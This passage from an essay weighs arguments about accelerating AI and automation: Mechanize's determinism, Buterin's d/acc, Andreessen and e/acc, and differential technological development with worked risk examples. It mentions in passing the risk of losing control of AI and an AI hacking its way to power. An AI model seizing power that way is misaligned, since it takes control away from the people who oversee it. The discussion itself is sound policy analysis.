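Chrysippus's reply to the Idle Argument also defends Calvin, who believed that God brings people to faith through preaching, so that if a conversion is fated, the sermon that leads to it is fated too. Calvin also rejected the excuse that Drago named after him, writing in the *Institutes* that providence does not excuse murderers and that God expects people to use the means they have to protect their lives. So people can consistently work for an outcome they believe is inevitable, but that belief doesn't make them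 blameless.

However, recruiting weakens the claim that the engineer makes no difference. In its advertisement, Mechanize invites her to "help accelerate the inevitable". If hiring her will bring automation closer, she is partly responsible for the time she saves and for whatever happens because of it. Otherwise, the invitation is empty. Mechanize might want her only to win business from its competitors, but then she would not be accelerating automation.

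It is a little unfair to accuse Barnett and colleagues of claiming to be blameless, because they never say that inevitability excuses them. They say that full automation will be good and that we should be glad of it. But they make their own part look small by describing humanity as a stream that flows where it must. *Water Above the Ocean*, which is also determinist, objects to this too and says that people of integrity should not pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity".

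Drago compares blaming incentives to saying "I was just following orders". The comparison is too harsh as a general rule, because pressure can reduce blame. George has children to support, and most people would forgive him more readily than a colleague with three other job offers. The comparison applies better to founders, because nobody was pressing them to start a company.

### Is earlier better?

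The determinists' best reply is that the outcome can be fixed while its timing is not. Marx wrote in the preface to *Capital* that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can shorten the birth pangs. If full automation is certain to come and will be good for people, there is a reason to hasten it, just as there is a reason to hurry a vaccine that someone else would otherwise finish next year. This position is consistent, and it explains why Mechanize recruits.

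But this reply hardly depends on inevitability. If an outcome is good, that is a reason to hasten it whether or not it is certain. If a harmful outcome is certain, that is a reason to delay it as long as possible, as we do with death. The argument therefore depends on the claims that automation will be good and that it would be better for it to come sooner. The second doesn't follow from the first, since parents can look forward to a baby they know is coming without wanting it to arrive two months early.

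Barnett and colleagues devote fewer than 200 words to these claims. They write that the benefits of automating all jobs "will likely far exceed the costs", and list material abundance, cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives, an unprecedented age of invention, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They don't say what the costs are, estimate their size, or explain who would receive the benefits. *Water Above the Ocean* calls this part of the essay a paragraph and a half of possibilities without evidence or argument.

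Medical cures are the best reason to hurry, because people who die waiting for them can't benefit later. About 5 million people die every month. If full automation led to cures that prevented half of all deaths, bringing automation forward by a month would save about 2.5 million lives.

The argument against delay is very strong if waiting a month only postpones the cures, but people could also use the month to make AI safer. The 2.5 million lives lost to a month's delay would be roughly 0.03% of the about 8 billion people alive. So if an extra month of preparation reduced the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than 0.03 percentage points, waiting would save more lives on average.

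Whether hurrying is better than waiting depends on how large the risk is and how quickly people can reduce it. If the risk were 10% and five more years of preparation would halve it, each month of waiting would remove about 0.08 percentage points, and waiting would be better. If the risk were instead 1%, each month would remove only about 0.008 points, and hurrying would be better. This calculation considers only people alive today, and counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting. To justify hurrying, Barnett and colleagues would need to argue that the risk is small or that time won't reduce it, and their essay does neither.

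People would also need a way to live without jobs. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett gave a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Low wages need not mean poverty, since pensioners already live without wages, and Barnett expects that people could also live on investments, charity or government payments. Mechanize points out in another article that rich countries already redistribute income on a huge scale, even though wealthy people have an obvious reason to prevent it.

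This is a reasonable argument, but today's welfare states developed in countries whose governments needed their citizens to work. Drago shares the worry in *Water Above the Ocean* that governments would neglect people whose labour they no longer needed. Barnett himself wrote that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that advanced AI could then be bad for human welfare.

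Drago and Barnett disagree about how likely this is, but either way, if most people are going to depend on payments rather than wages, they will be much safer if the law guarantees those payments before their labour loses its value. Pension systems took decades to build, and workers had the power to strike for them. Hastening automation leaves less time to put similar guarantees in place.

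## What does Buterin's techno-optimism claim?

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin advises engineers who doubt that faster is better to keep building, even profitable things, but to be much more selective about what they build. He illustrated the essay with three versions of a popular internet drawing, which he described in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. In the version for people who distrust technology, a boy on a road has a bright castle behind him and a dark one ahead. In the accelerationists' version, a bear is chasing him towards the bright castle, so he only has to run. In Buterin's own version, the bear is still there, but the road forks towards the two castles, so the boy has to move but can choose which way to go.

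### From the gains of technology to the dangers of AI

Buterin begins with how much technology has done for people. A chart of life expectancy over the past century shows dips for the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine are far larger. He infers that even a ten-year delay would do great harm, and he is uneasy about proposals to slow technology down. He thinks, for example, that American regulators are far too willing to hold up new drugs.

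But the chart shows only an overall result, and technologies as different as vaccines and nerve gas did not contribute equally to it. Buterin therefore argues that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that companies pursuing profit won't automatically find the right direction. One of his examples is London's 1952 smog. Air in rich cities is far cleaner now, and he thinks this is because people deliberately cleaned it, just as they acted to save the ozone layer and improve solar panels.

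Smoke is a good test, because a factory owner gains little by cleaning air that everyone breathes. Parliament restricted coal smoke in 1956. But Buterin also notes that London's air was even dirtier in the late nineteenth century, so it had been improving for decades before the law, and many households later gave up coal partly because gas was more convenient. Deliberate effort and the market both seem to have helped.

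AI complicates Buterin's optimism because he thinks it may be a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. If AI is like the printing press and the aeroplane, history suggests that the pessimists will be wrong again. If it is a new kind of mind, its rise is more like that of humans over other primates. The life expectancy chart would then be a poor guide, because it covers a period when humans were the most intelligent species. In March 2024 he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%.

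He also fears that AI will remove an old limit on tyranny. Rulers have always needed many officials and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. With automated surveillance and robot armies, rulers might need hardly anyone. Putting a single body in charge of AI could reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of tyranny.

In all nine informal polls Buterin ran, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one company, government or international body monopolise it. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so they were always likely to oppose central control. The polls are therefore weak evidence about what the public wants.

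### The meanings of "d"

Buterin calls his programme d/acc, after the e/acc movement. The "d" can stand for "defensive", because he wants technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. It can also stand for "decentralised", because he wants people to have ways to protect themselves without depending on a powerful central body, as a household does when it filters its own water.

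Another meaning is "democratic". Buterin likes tools that help large groups make decisions, such as Pol.is, software that finds points on which otherwise opposed groups agree. He admits that calling such tools defensive is a stretch. Finally, "differential" refers to the order in which technologies arrive. Buterin wants to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, an idea he took from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

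These aims can conflict. A national missile shield is defensive, but it gives one government a lot of power. A model with open weights is decentralised, but attackers can run it too. Buterin gives no rule for ranking the aims, though he leans towards decentralisation. He is wary of military technology even when it helps defend Ukraine, because he doesn't trust any country to stay both good and dominant.

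Nielsen doubts that open technology spreads power as widely as Buterin hopes. Nielsen could in principle rewrite his open-source browser, but in practice he has to accept it as it is, and only a tiny fraction of people have the skill to change it. He thinks that the more technology shapes people's lives, the more control its makers have over everyone else.

Buterin's preference for defence comes partly from an experiment with Gitcoin Grants, which funds shared projects in the Ethereum community. Some of the money went to social media personalities whom other members disliked, so he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Lots of people hated the change. He concluded that groups find it much harder to respond to things they think are bad than to support things they think are good. Defensive technology can make some of those responses unnecessary. If scientists can make vaccines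 faster, for instance, governments have less reason to pursue people who spread a disease.

### Four areas of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into four areas. Two concern physical threats, large and microscopic, and the other two concern computers and information.

At the large scale, Buterin thinks people undervalue infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation. His example is Starlink, a satellite internet service that has helped keep Ukraine connected during the war, and he would like villages to have equally resilient supplies of electricity and food. Starlink is an odd model for decentralisation, though, because one company runs it and can decide where it works.

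His biological examples include cleaner indoor air. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined an airborne plague in which each infected person infects 18 others, and suggested that filters or ultraviolet lamps might cut that number to nine. A single case would then lead to 729 infections in the third round instead of 5,832. The disease would still spread very quickly, so clean air would mainly allow more time for other measures, such as vaccines.

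Cyber defence covers attacks in which reasonable people can agree who the attacker is, such as a theft from someone's online wallet. Buterin's favourite tools are zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a statement without revealing anything else. A visitor to a website could prove that she holds a valid passport without giving her name. The system would also produce an anonymous code that stayed the same each time she tried, so she couldn't pose as a thousand people.

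Information defence deals with scams and falsehoods, where people often disagree about who is attacking whom. Buterin admires Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts and favours notes that people with different politics find helpful. Suppose 80 of 100 voters lean right and 20 lean left. A partisan note that pleases everyone on the right and nobody on the left gets 80 votes, while a factual one that pleases 70% of each side gets 70. A simple count would favour the partisan note, but Community Notes is designed to favour the factual one.

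### Mountains and steppes

Buterin values defence because it saves lives and because he thinks it helps free societies survive. For example, he thinks Switzerland can leave much of its power to its provinces and decide major questions by referendum partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. On the Eurasian steppes, where armies could move easily, people had to conquer or be conquered, and he thinks this encouraged harsh rule. He also cites the historian Sarah Paine's contrast between sea powers such as Britain, which tended to value trade and openness, and land powers with neighbours to fear.

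The pattern has many exceptions. Afghanistan and North Korea are mountainous but unfree. The sea protected Tokugawa Japan, yet military rulers governed it for more than 250 years. Britain was fairly free at home but ruled much of its empire by force. At most, safety from invasion makes free government easier to keep.

Whether a barrier helps freedom also depends on whom it protects. Buterin gives another example, Zomia, a highland region of Asia where people used the mountains to stay out of the reach of states, but mountains can also protect a tyrant. Defensive technology therefore does most for freedom when ordinary people control it, which is a good reason for Buterin to want it decentralised.

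If Buterin is right about defence, defensive technology could also weaken the military pressure that Dafoe describes. Technology that made every country harder to attack would give them all some of the freedom that the sea gave Japan, though they would still face economic competition. Nielsen thinks that anyone who justifies building advanced AI by asking "what if China did it first?" has already ceded a lot of agency to something larger than any human being.

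### Andreessen's machine

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, sees much less need for steering. He describes markets and technology together as a "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. Entrepreneurs look for high prices and find cheaper ways to meet the demand. Prices then fall, and people spend the money they save on other things, which creates new demand. Andreessen thinks this process can go on forever because human wants are endless. He also thinks more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology causes.

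He argues that central planners can't do better, because the people closest to the buyers have the knowledge planners need. This is a strong argument against planning a whole economy, but it is weaker against Buterin, who wants to influence what people build and leave most decisions to them.

Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it creates, and concludes that innovation is inherently philanthropic. But the estimate can also support Buterin's case, because markets can favour the wrong technology whenever some inventors keep a larger share of the benefits than others. Suppose a company can develop either a chatbot worth $100 million to the world, of which it would keep 10%, or an air filter worth $200 million, of which it would keep 2%. If both cost the same to develop, the company will choose the chatbot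 and earn $10 million instead of $4 million, although the filter would do twice as much good.

The two men disagree most sharply about AI. Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths it could have prevented, and he calls those deaths "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names for what he sees as a sixty-year campaign against technology. Buterin also worries about the harm from delay, but he weighs it against the chance that AI will kill people.

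Andreessen has faith in the machine, but he doesn't think its course is fixed. He complains that bad ideas effectively outlawed nuclear fission, which he calls perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. He ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is open and that we are all responsible for it. If ideas can stop a technology, it is hard to see why they couldn't also redirect one.

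### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, makes a similar case for markets but bases it on physics. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes the May 2022 tweet that introduced it, from an account called Beff Jezos. Guillaume Verdon, the man behind the account, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at "zero or near zero", according to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*.

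In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in the Beff Jezos newsletter in 2022, the movement's founders start from the idea that the universe favours arrangements of matter that are good at capturing useful energy and turning it into entropy, or disorder. Life does this, and intelligence helps life do it better. Companies compete for resources in much the same way, so the founders regard capitalism as a form of intelligence. They think regulators can't control such a complicated system, and want to let it adapt by itself.

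They also appeal to the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members vary more in fitness. They argue that regulation slows progress because it reduces variety. But fitness in Fisher's sense is about leaving descendants, not about benefiting anyone. A virus with many variants can also adapt quickly while harming the people it infects.

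It also doesn't follow that people should want whatever the universe favours. According to a contributor to the online discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, accelerationists tend to answer this objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. This resembles the ancient Idle Argument, with thermodynamics in place of fate. The movement's manifesto includes a similar claim, reported by Santiago Cortés in *E/acc rising*, that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". Yet the movement's founders want people to help accelerate that engine, so they must think that people can at least affect the timing.

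The founders of e/acc have no particular loyalty to biological life, and some of them expect intelligence to move to other materials so that it can spread to the stars. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Verdon as willing to accept human extinction for the sake of growth, though some readers dispute this. Mowshowitz adds that perhaps 15% of people who use the e/acc label endorse such a view in surveys. Most people who use the label may simply like technology and dislike regulation, which would put them closer to Andreessen.

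### What each of them leaves open

The table compares the three views on the five questions and on what drives progress.

| Question about advanced AI | Buterin | Andreessen | e/acc's founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it comes | Yes, eventually, unless a very powerful world government prevents it | Yes, if people don't block it | Yes, because nature favours it |
| When | People can delay it, at a cost | The sooner the better, since delay costs lives | People can bring it sooner |
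| In what order | Defences should come first, and people must arrange this | The market decides | Free competition decides |
| In what form | Preferably tools that make people more capable | Both independent machines and tools for people | Possibly minds that succeed biological ones |
| In whose hands | Many people's | Private firms', with America and its allies strong | Those of the most successful competitors |
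| What drives progress | Deliberate, coordinated effort as well as markets | Free markets | Competition, which follows from physics |

Buterin is closer to the determinists than his drawing suggests, because he expects someone to build superintelligence eventually. He thinks people have more choice over the other four questions. Andreessen is more worried than either Buterin or the founders of e/acc that people will stop the technology altogether.

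Ethereum gives Buterin some evidence that people can coordinate without a government. One program, Prysm, once ran more than 70% of the network, which made Ethereum dangerously dependent on it. Community members deliberately promoted alternatives, and Prysm's share fell below 45%. But people who own Ethereum's currency benefit when the network is secure, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI would fall on people outside the company that built it.

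Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, thought the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a prominent account warning of extinction had shared approvingly. He suggested that a cynic might say this was because Buterin refused to pick a side. Buterin replied that people have to decide what to accelerate, not only whether to go faster or slower.

How much steering seems worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the risk. Wiblin observed that if the chance of AI going rogue is one in 1,000, the benefits of speed easily outweigh the risk, and if it is one in two, carrying on as now would be crazy. Buterin's estimate falls between these, where the answer is much less clear. Someone who agrees with Verdon that the risk is almost zero has little reason to delay AI, but could still want better defences against hackers and plagues.

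### Who will pay for defence?

Nielsen admires the essay but thinks it leaves a key problem unsolved. Safety is often a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so companies tend to supply too little of it. To correct this, somebody has to change what is profitable, and Buterin doesn't specify how. Nielsen compares this to putting a price on carbon, and mentions taxing the harms AI does. He also thinks the world would be better off in the long run if the makers of covid vaccines had earned ten times as much profit, presumably because more companies would then prepare for the next pandemic.

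Buterin raised the same objection in the interview. Part of his answer is that many builders want to save the world, and especially to be the ones who save it, rather than simply to maximise profit. A good argument about what to build can therefore influence them directly. There is some evidence for this. His essay inspired Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, to launch a programme for defensive companies, which offered founders 12 weeks of living expenses in return for an option to invest $250,000.

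Buterin has also funded defence himself, largely by accident. In 2021 he gave away Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency somebody had sent him. He expected the recipients to get perhaps $25 million for it, but they got $470 million. Over half went to covid relief and medical infrastructure in India, and some went to Balvi, a fund for research on airborne disease.

These examples don't solve Nielsen's problem. An incubator can help companies that will eventually find customers, and nobody can count on another windfall from a joke currency. Buterin thinks several neglected defences against disease would together need at most $5 billion of government money, a small sum for a government but more than most volunteers can provide. He accepts government intervention where changing the culture isn't enough, so he could support taxes or subsidies like those Nielsen has in mind without changing much of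 his philosophy.

Another worry is that people will use the label d/acc for whatever they already wanted to do. Wiblin suggested that opponents of technology could always say a builder should be working on something else. Buterin replied that accelerationists could also describe their own products as defensive. He has seen this kind of relabelling in Ethereum, where a blog post from him may produce a 10% change in behaviour and a 90% change in how people describe what they were already doing. He said that good ideas need "teeth", with people who care about the goal enforcing them, but that this is true of any ideology. He is right, but this leaves open who would enforce d/acc.

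Buterin's critics also ask what use a 50-year programme would be if superintelligence arrives in five years. He answered in March 2024 that he couldn't rule out 5, 50 or 500 years, so it made sense to prepare for all of them, and that long-term projects also give people a reason to buy time. He thought then that AI had improved less over the previous year than many people expected. It has improved a great deal since, so the objection is now harder to dismiss.

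### Technologies that serve both attack and defence

Nielsen thinks sorting technologies into offensive and defensive ones will be surprisingly difficult, because most can serve either purpose. Many countries with nuclear weapons, for example, describe them as defensive. A country could let people die by withholding a vaccine, but that wouldn't make the vaccine a weapon. He finds it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though he admits this can be tricky too.

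Buterin anticipated the problem in *My techno-optimism* and compared the concept of defence to that of freedom. People disagree about whether high taxes make a society less free, but they don't give up on the idea of freedom. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the concept of defence, since some cases are clear. But builders and funders must also decide about unclear cases, including AI.

One way to judge such cases is to ask what would happen if everyone had the technology. Epidemics would be smaller if everyone had air filters, but nobody would be safer if everyone had nerve gas. Buterin reasons similarly about AI that finds flaws in software. If attackers and programmers both had a perfect version, programmers would use it to fix their code before releasing it, and attackers would have nothing to find. The test works less well for the period before everyone has the technology, when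 an attacker who gets it first can do a lot of damage.

### When one failure is enough

In a reply to the essay, which Wiblin relayed to Buterin in the interview, the computer scientist Wei Dai said that AI may favour attackers overall. AI will probably speed up research in many fields at once, and a single field where attack is much easier than defence could be enough for a catastrophe. If AI opens up ten new kinds of attack, and defenders have an independent 90% chance of keeping up with each, they have only about a 35% chance of keeping up with all ten.

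Buterin answered that strong defences in one field can make up for weak ones in another. Cannons defeated castles, but he isn't sure warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. He also thinks better computer security would rule out every disaster in which an AI has to hack its way to power. But he conceded that the transition could be rocky, and strong defences can make up for weak ones only if people survive the first attack.

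Nielsen worries most about what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivially easy to make once people knew how. An example would be a deadly, fast-spreading germ that anyone could grow in a kitchen. He thinks d/acc is very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he considers it a good start, but thinks the only sensible protection would be to avoid discovering them. Buterin doesn't rule out such restraint. He told 80,000 Hours that he was open to the possibility that particular fields would have to slow down even with much better defences.

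## How could building one technology first change the outcome?

The "differential" in d/acc refers to differential technological development, the plan to build protective technologies before dangerous ones. The plan could work even if determinists are right that every important technology will eventually arrive, so people can accept that half of their case and still believe in it.

### Where the idea came from

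The practice is much older than the name. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the followers of Mo Zi, a philosopher of China's Warring States period, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege. They hoped to make conquest impractical, but the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He thought nobody could stop a technology likely to make a lot of money, because no ban is perfect. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few illegal factories do limited harm. It would be useless against a microscopic machine that could copy itself and destroy the living world, because one machine would be enough. But Bostrom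 argued that people can change how fast technologies develop, and possibly the order in which they arrive. For example, people could delay biological weapons and speed up vaccines and sensors. Nielsen (2024) quotes and criticises this argument in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*.

Bostrom later put the underlying assumption more boldly, as the "technology completion conjecture": unless research more or less stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. Sandberg points out that this concerns the very long run. Technologies can still arrive in many different orders before then, and some orders are much more dangerous than others.

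Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from devices to knowledge, according to LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress*. Their version also includes philosophical work on what would make an AI safe, provided it gets ahead of work on making AI more capable. Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and three colleagues later wrote what they believe is the first full academic treatment, *Differential technology development* (2022). They advise governments and funders to consider many technologies together and time some to reduce the risk from others.

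Sandberg was one of the five, as was Allan Dafoe, who thinks competition largely fixes the long-run course of technology. That view is compatible with trying to build one technology before another, because a government that can't prevent a weapon over two centuries may still be able to get a defence against it ten years sooner.

The table shows the approaches that Sandbrink and colleagues recommend.

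| Approach | How it lowers the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the dangerous technology itself | Electronic locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive technology | Protects people without changing the dangerous technology | A vaccine against an engineered virus |
| Substitute technology | Provides the same benefit with less danger | Solar panels in place of coal |
| Delay | Gives people more time to prepare protection | Refusing to fund research that makes viruses more contagious |

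The order of development matters even within a single project. The United States had already built thousands of nuclear weapons when it began fitting them with electronic locks in the 1960s. Sandberg says that officers resented the locks and may have set the codes to all zeros. Security engineers say that protection should be designed in from the start rather than added later, which Sandberg regards as differential development on a small scale.

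Sandberg also imagines a larger change of order, in which people invent vaccines before they cross oceans. He sees no strong reason why this couldn't have happened, and thinks vaccines would have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas after 1492. This assumes that someone would have vaccinated the people living there, even though Europeans wanted their land.

### Why an early start can matter so much

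Building a technology early can also make it cheaper. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of aircraft fell by the same percentage each time the total number built doubled. According to Our World in Data, many other technologies follow the same pattern, and the percentage is called the learning rate. If the rate is *L*, the cost after *n* doublings is the original cost multiplied by (1 − *L*)^*n*. With a learning rate of 20%, ten doublings reduce the cost to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the original. But ten doublings require total production to grow 1,024-fold, so somebody has to buy the expensive early versions.

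Suppose a new kind of solar panel costs $10 a watt when factories have made one megawatt of it, and power companies will pay only $1.07. Ten doublings of total production would bring the cost down to that price, but until then buyers would have to pay a total of about $500 million more than the panels were worth to them. A single company has little reason to spend the money, because its competitors would copy many of the improvements. A government might spend it, since it would have to pay only until the panels could compete.

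The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how an early lead can also determine which of two technologies survives. In a simplified example, buyers arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to prefer technology A or technology B. Buyers value their favourite 3 points more than the other, but every earlier sale of a technology adds 1 point to its value for everyone, perhaps because more people know how to repair it. At first, all buyers choose their favourite. Once A happens to be four sales ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A, so A's lead keeps growing.

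One of the technologies will certainly take over in this way, after an average of 16 sales, but nobody can know in advance which one. If a government buys three units of A before any other buyer arrives, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 88%. Once B is 30 sales ahead, the same three purchases would not change the outcome. This is called path dependence, and it is the best reason for builders to act early.

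Arthur's examples included American nuclear power. The US Navy chose reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines, and that experience gave the design a head start when power companies began building reactors. A head start matters less if one technology is clearly better or if the advantage of having more users soon levels off. Early purchases can help determine which path is cheaper, even if Dafoe is right that societies often just took the cheaper one.

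### Solar power

Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. The cells were far too expensive for ordinary use, but they suited satellites, which had few other ways to get power for years at a time. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels on a large scale in 1994. In 2000 Germany passed a law that guaranteed panel owners a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years, at several times the market rate, and added the cost to customers' bills. Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply the German market, and from about 2011 China also subsidised demand at home.

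Our World in Data estimates that solar panel prices have fallen by about 20% with each doubling of capacity. VDMA's *ITRPV 17 Edition* (2026), an industry roadmap, calculates a faster rate of 26% for 1976 to 2025. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price to about 5% of the original. Part of the difference reflects a recent glut. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) reports that overcapacity and fierce competition drove prices down sharply in 2023 and 2024, and that panels cost about 9 cents a watt at the end of 2025. When manufacturers sell at a loss, prices fall faster than costs, so 26% may overstate how much they learned. Both rates also exclude the cost of the labour, land and grid connections that a solar farm needs.

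In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin denies that cheap solar power was a "preordained part of the energy tech tree" and credits decades of concern about the climate. The learning curve can't prove this by itself, because sales and prices affect each other. But few German households would have bought panels in 2000 without the guaranteed price, so policy very probably made solar power cheap sooner. It's harder to say whether it would have become cheap eventually anyway, though the satellite market and the computer industry's work on silicon might have been enough, given several more decades.

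A substitute also has to displace the technology it is meant to replace. Renewable energy supplies about a third of the world's electricity, not close to half as Drago writes, and much of that third comes from dams. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were still around record levels in 2025. Cheap solar panels have made it easier to close coal plants, but people still have to decide to close them.

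### The ozone layer

The history of the ozone layer shows how a ban and a substitute can reinforce each other. Early refrigerators used ammonia and other poisonous gases, which sometimes leaked. Manufacturers replaced them with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are neither poisonous nor flammable. Nielsen counts this change as a case of the market reducing risk. But CFCs created a new danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light.

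Shoppers could do little about this, because a family that bought a different refrigerator would pay the whole cost and get almost none of the benefit. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Chemical companies had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely given up for lack of a market, which the treaty now created. As substitutes appeared, stricter rules became easier to accept, and in 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production and help poorer countries pay for the change.

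According to a 2023 United Nations assessment, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. Cheating raised emissions of one banned CFC after 2012. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery became public. Some substitutes also turned out to warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

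Companies put serious effort into developing many of the substitutes for CFCs only when they expected governments to restrict CFCs. So although Barnett and colleagues could say that CFCs were easy to give up because good substitutes existed, the restraint helped create those substitutes.

### A gap of three years

A simple example shows how much the order of two technologies can matter. Suppose an attack, such as a new way of making a deadly virus, becomes possible in year 5, and a defence that stops it completely arrives in year 8. If each unprotected year carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all three is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94.1%, so the total risk is about 5.9%.

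Bringing the defence forward to year 6 leaves one unprotected year and cuts the risk to 2%. Delaying the attack to year 7 does the same. Doubling the speed of all research also helps, because the attack then arrives in year 2.5 and the defence in year 4. That leaves one and a half unprotected years and a risk of about 3%.

Acceleration helps here only because the danger builds up with time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* calls this a state risk and gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth the longer people go without a way to deflect it. A step risk comes from the change itself, such as switching on an untested AI, so hurrying doesn't reduce it.

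The table compares the two kinds of risk. A "step" is the amount of research people would normally do in a year. Each step taken after the attack becomes possible and before the defence arrives carries a 2% risk.

| Change | Attack possible | Defence arrives | Risk if danger comes with each year | Risk if danger comes with each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 5 | Year 8 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
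| Hurry the defence | Year 5 | Year 6 | 2% | 2% |
| Delay the attack | Year 7 | Year 8 | 2% | 2% |
| Double the speed of all research | Year 2.5 | Year 4 | 3% | 5.9% |
| Halve the speed of all research | Year 10 | Year 16 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Double the speed of everything except the defence | Year 2.5 | Year 8 | 10.5% | 19.9% |

Steering, by speeding up the defence or delaying the attack, lowers the risk in both columns. Slowing everything equally never lowers the risk in this example, and can raise it a lot.

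Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a more general case for speed. If the danger depends only on what people know how to make, the total risk depends on how long they spend at each level of technology, so moving through the levels faster reduces it. Once a danger exists, stopping for good would be the worst choice. At a risk of 2% a year, a society that stopped between the attack and the defence would have only a 13% chance of lasting a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that people will pay more for safety as they get richer, and conclude that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may be high.

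But Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which acceleration reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero, because precautions improve on a fixed timetable while technology speeds up. Similarly, in the last row of the table, faster research elsewhere can leave people unprotected for longer if a defence has to wait for medical trials or a treaty. General acceleration also brings the attack forward from year 5 to year 2.5, which gives someone who cares mainly about the next few years another reason for caution.

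*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) recommends treating faster science and lower technological risk as separate goals. It finds only weak evidence that faster science adds much to the risk of extinction, and suggests that funders can usually set catastrophic biological risk aside when judging ways to speed up science. Setting that risk aside makes sense for general improvements, such as simpler grant applications, but less sense for research that is likely to produce a means of attack long before a defence against it.

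### When slowing down becomes steering

A slowdown can reduce the risk if protective work continues in the meantime. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, more capable models and safety research. The scenario uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75% if development runs at full speed through its most dangerous 18 months. That is far higher than the medians of 5% to 10% that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers.

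In this scenario, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the risk from 75% to 40%. Waiting adds little risk, because the early models are not very dangerous, and each month of safety research removes 8.3% of the danger from every later model. Because Gan chose the 8.3% to make the pause produce the 40% that the forecasters had suggested, the result is an illustration rather than independent evidence that a pause would work.

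Gan's more original point is that computing power keeps growing during the pause. After a year, the laboratory could follow its original schedule using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving much more for safety research. But nobody has measured how much protection this research provides. If it were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could keep the danger below Gan's monthly limit with a delay of a year or less.

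### What the argument assumes

The case for steering assumes that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance, and that they can develop one without the other. It also assumes that an adequate defence is possible, and that people will pay for it and use it.

People have often been wrong about what a technology would do. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated the work and used it to design stealth aircraft.

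Nielsen thinks the problem casts doubt on the whole category. A shield against nuclear missiles might make a country more willing to strike first, and its enemy might attack before the shield was ready. A brain-computer implant might help people keep up with AI, or let a company influence their thoughts. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but many people see it as a tool of tyranny.

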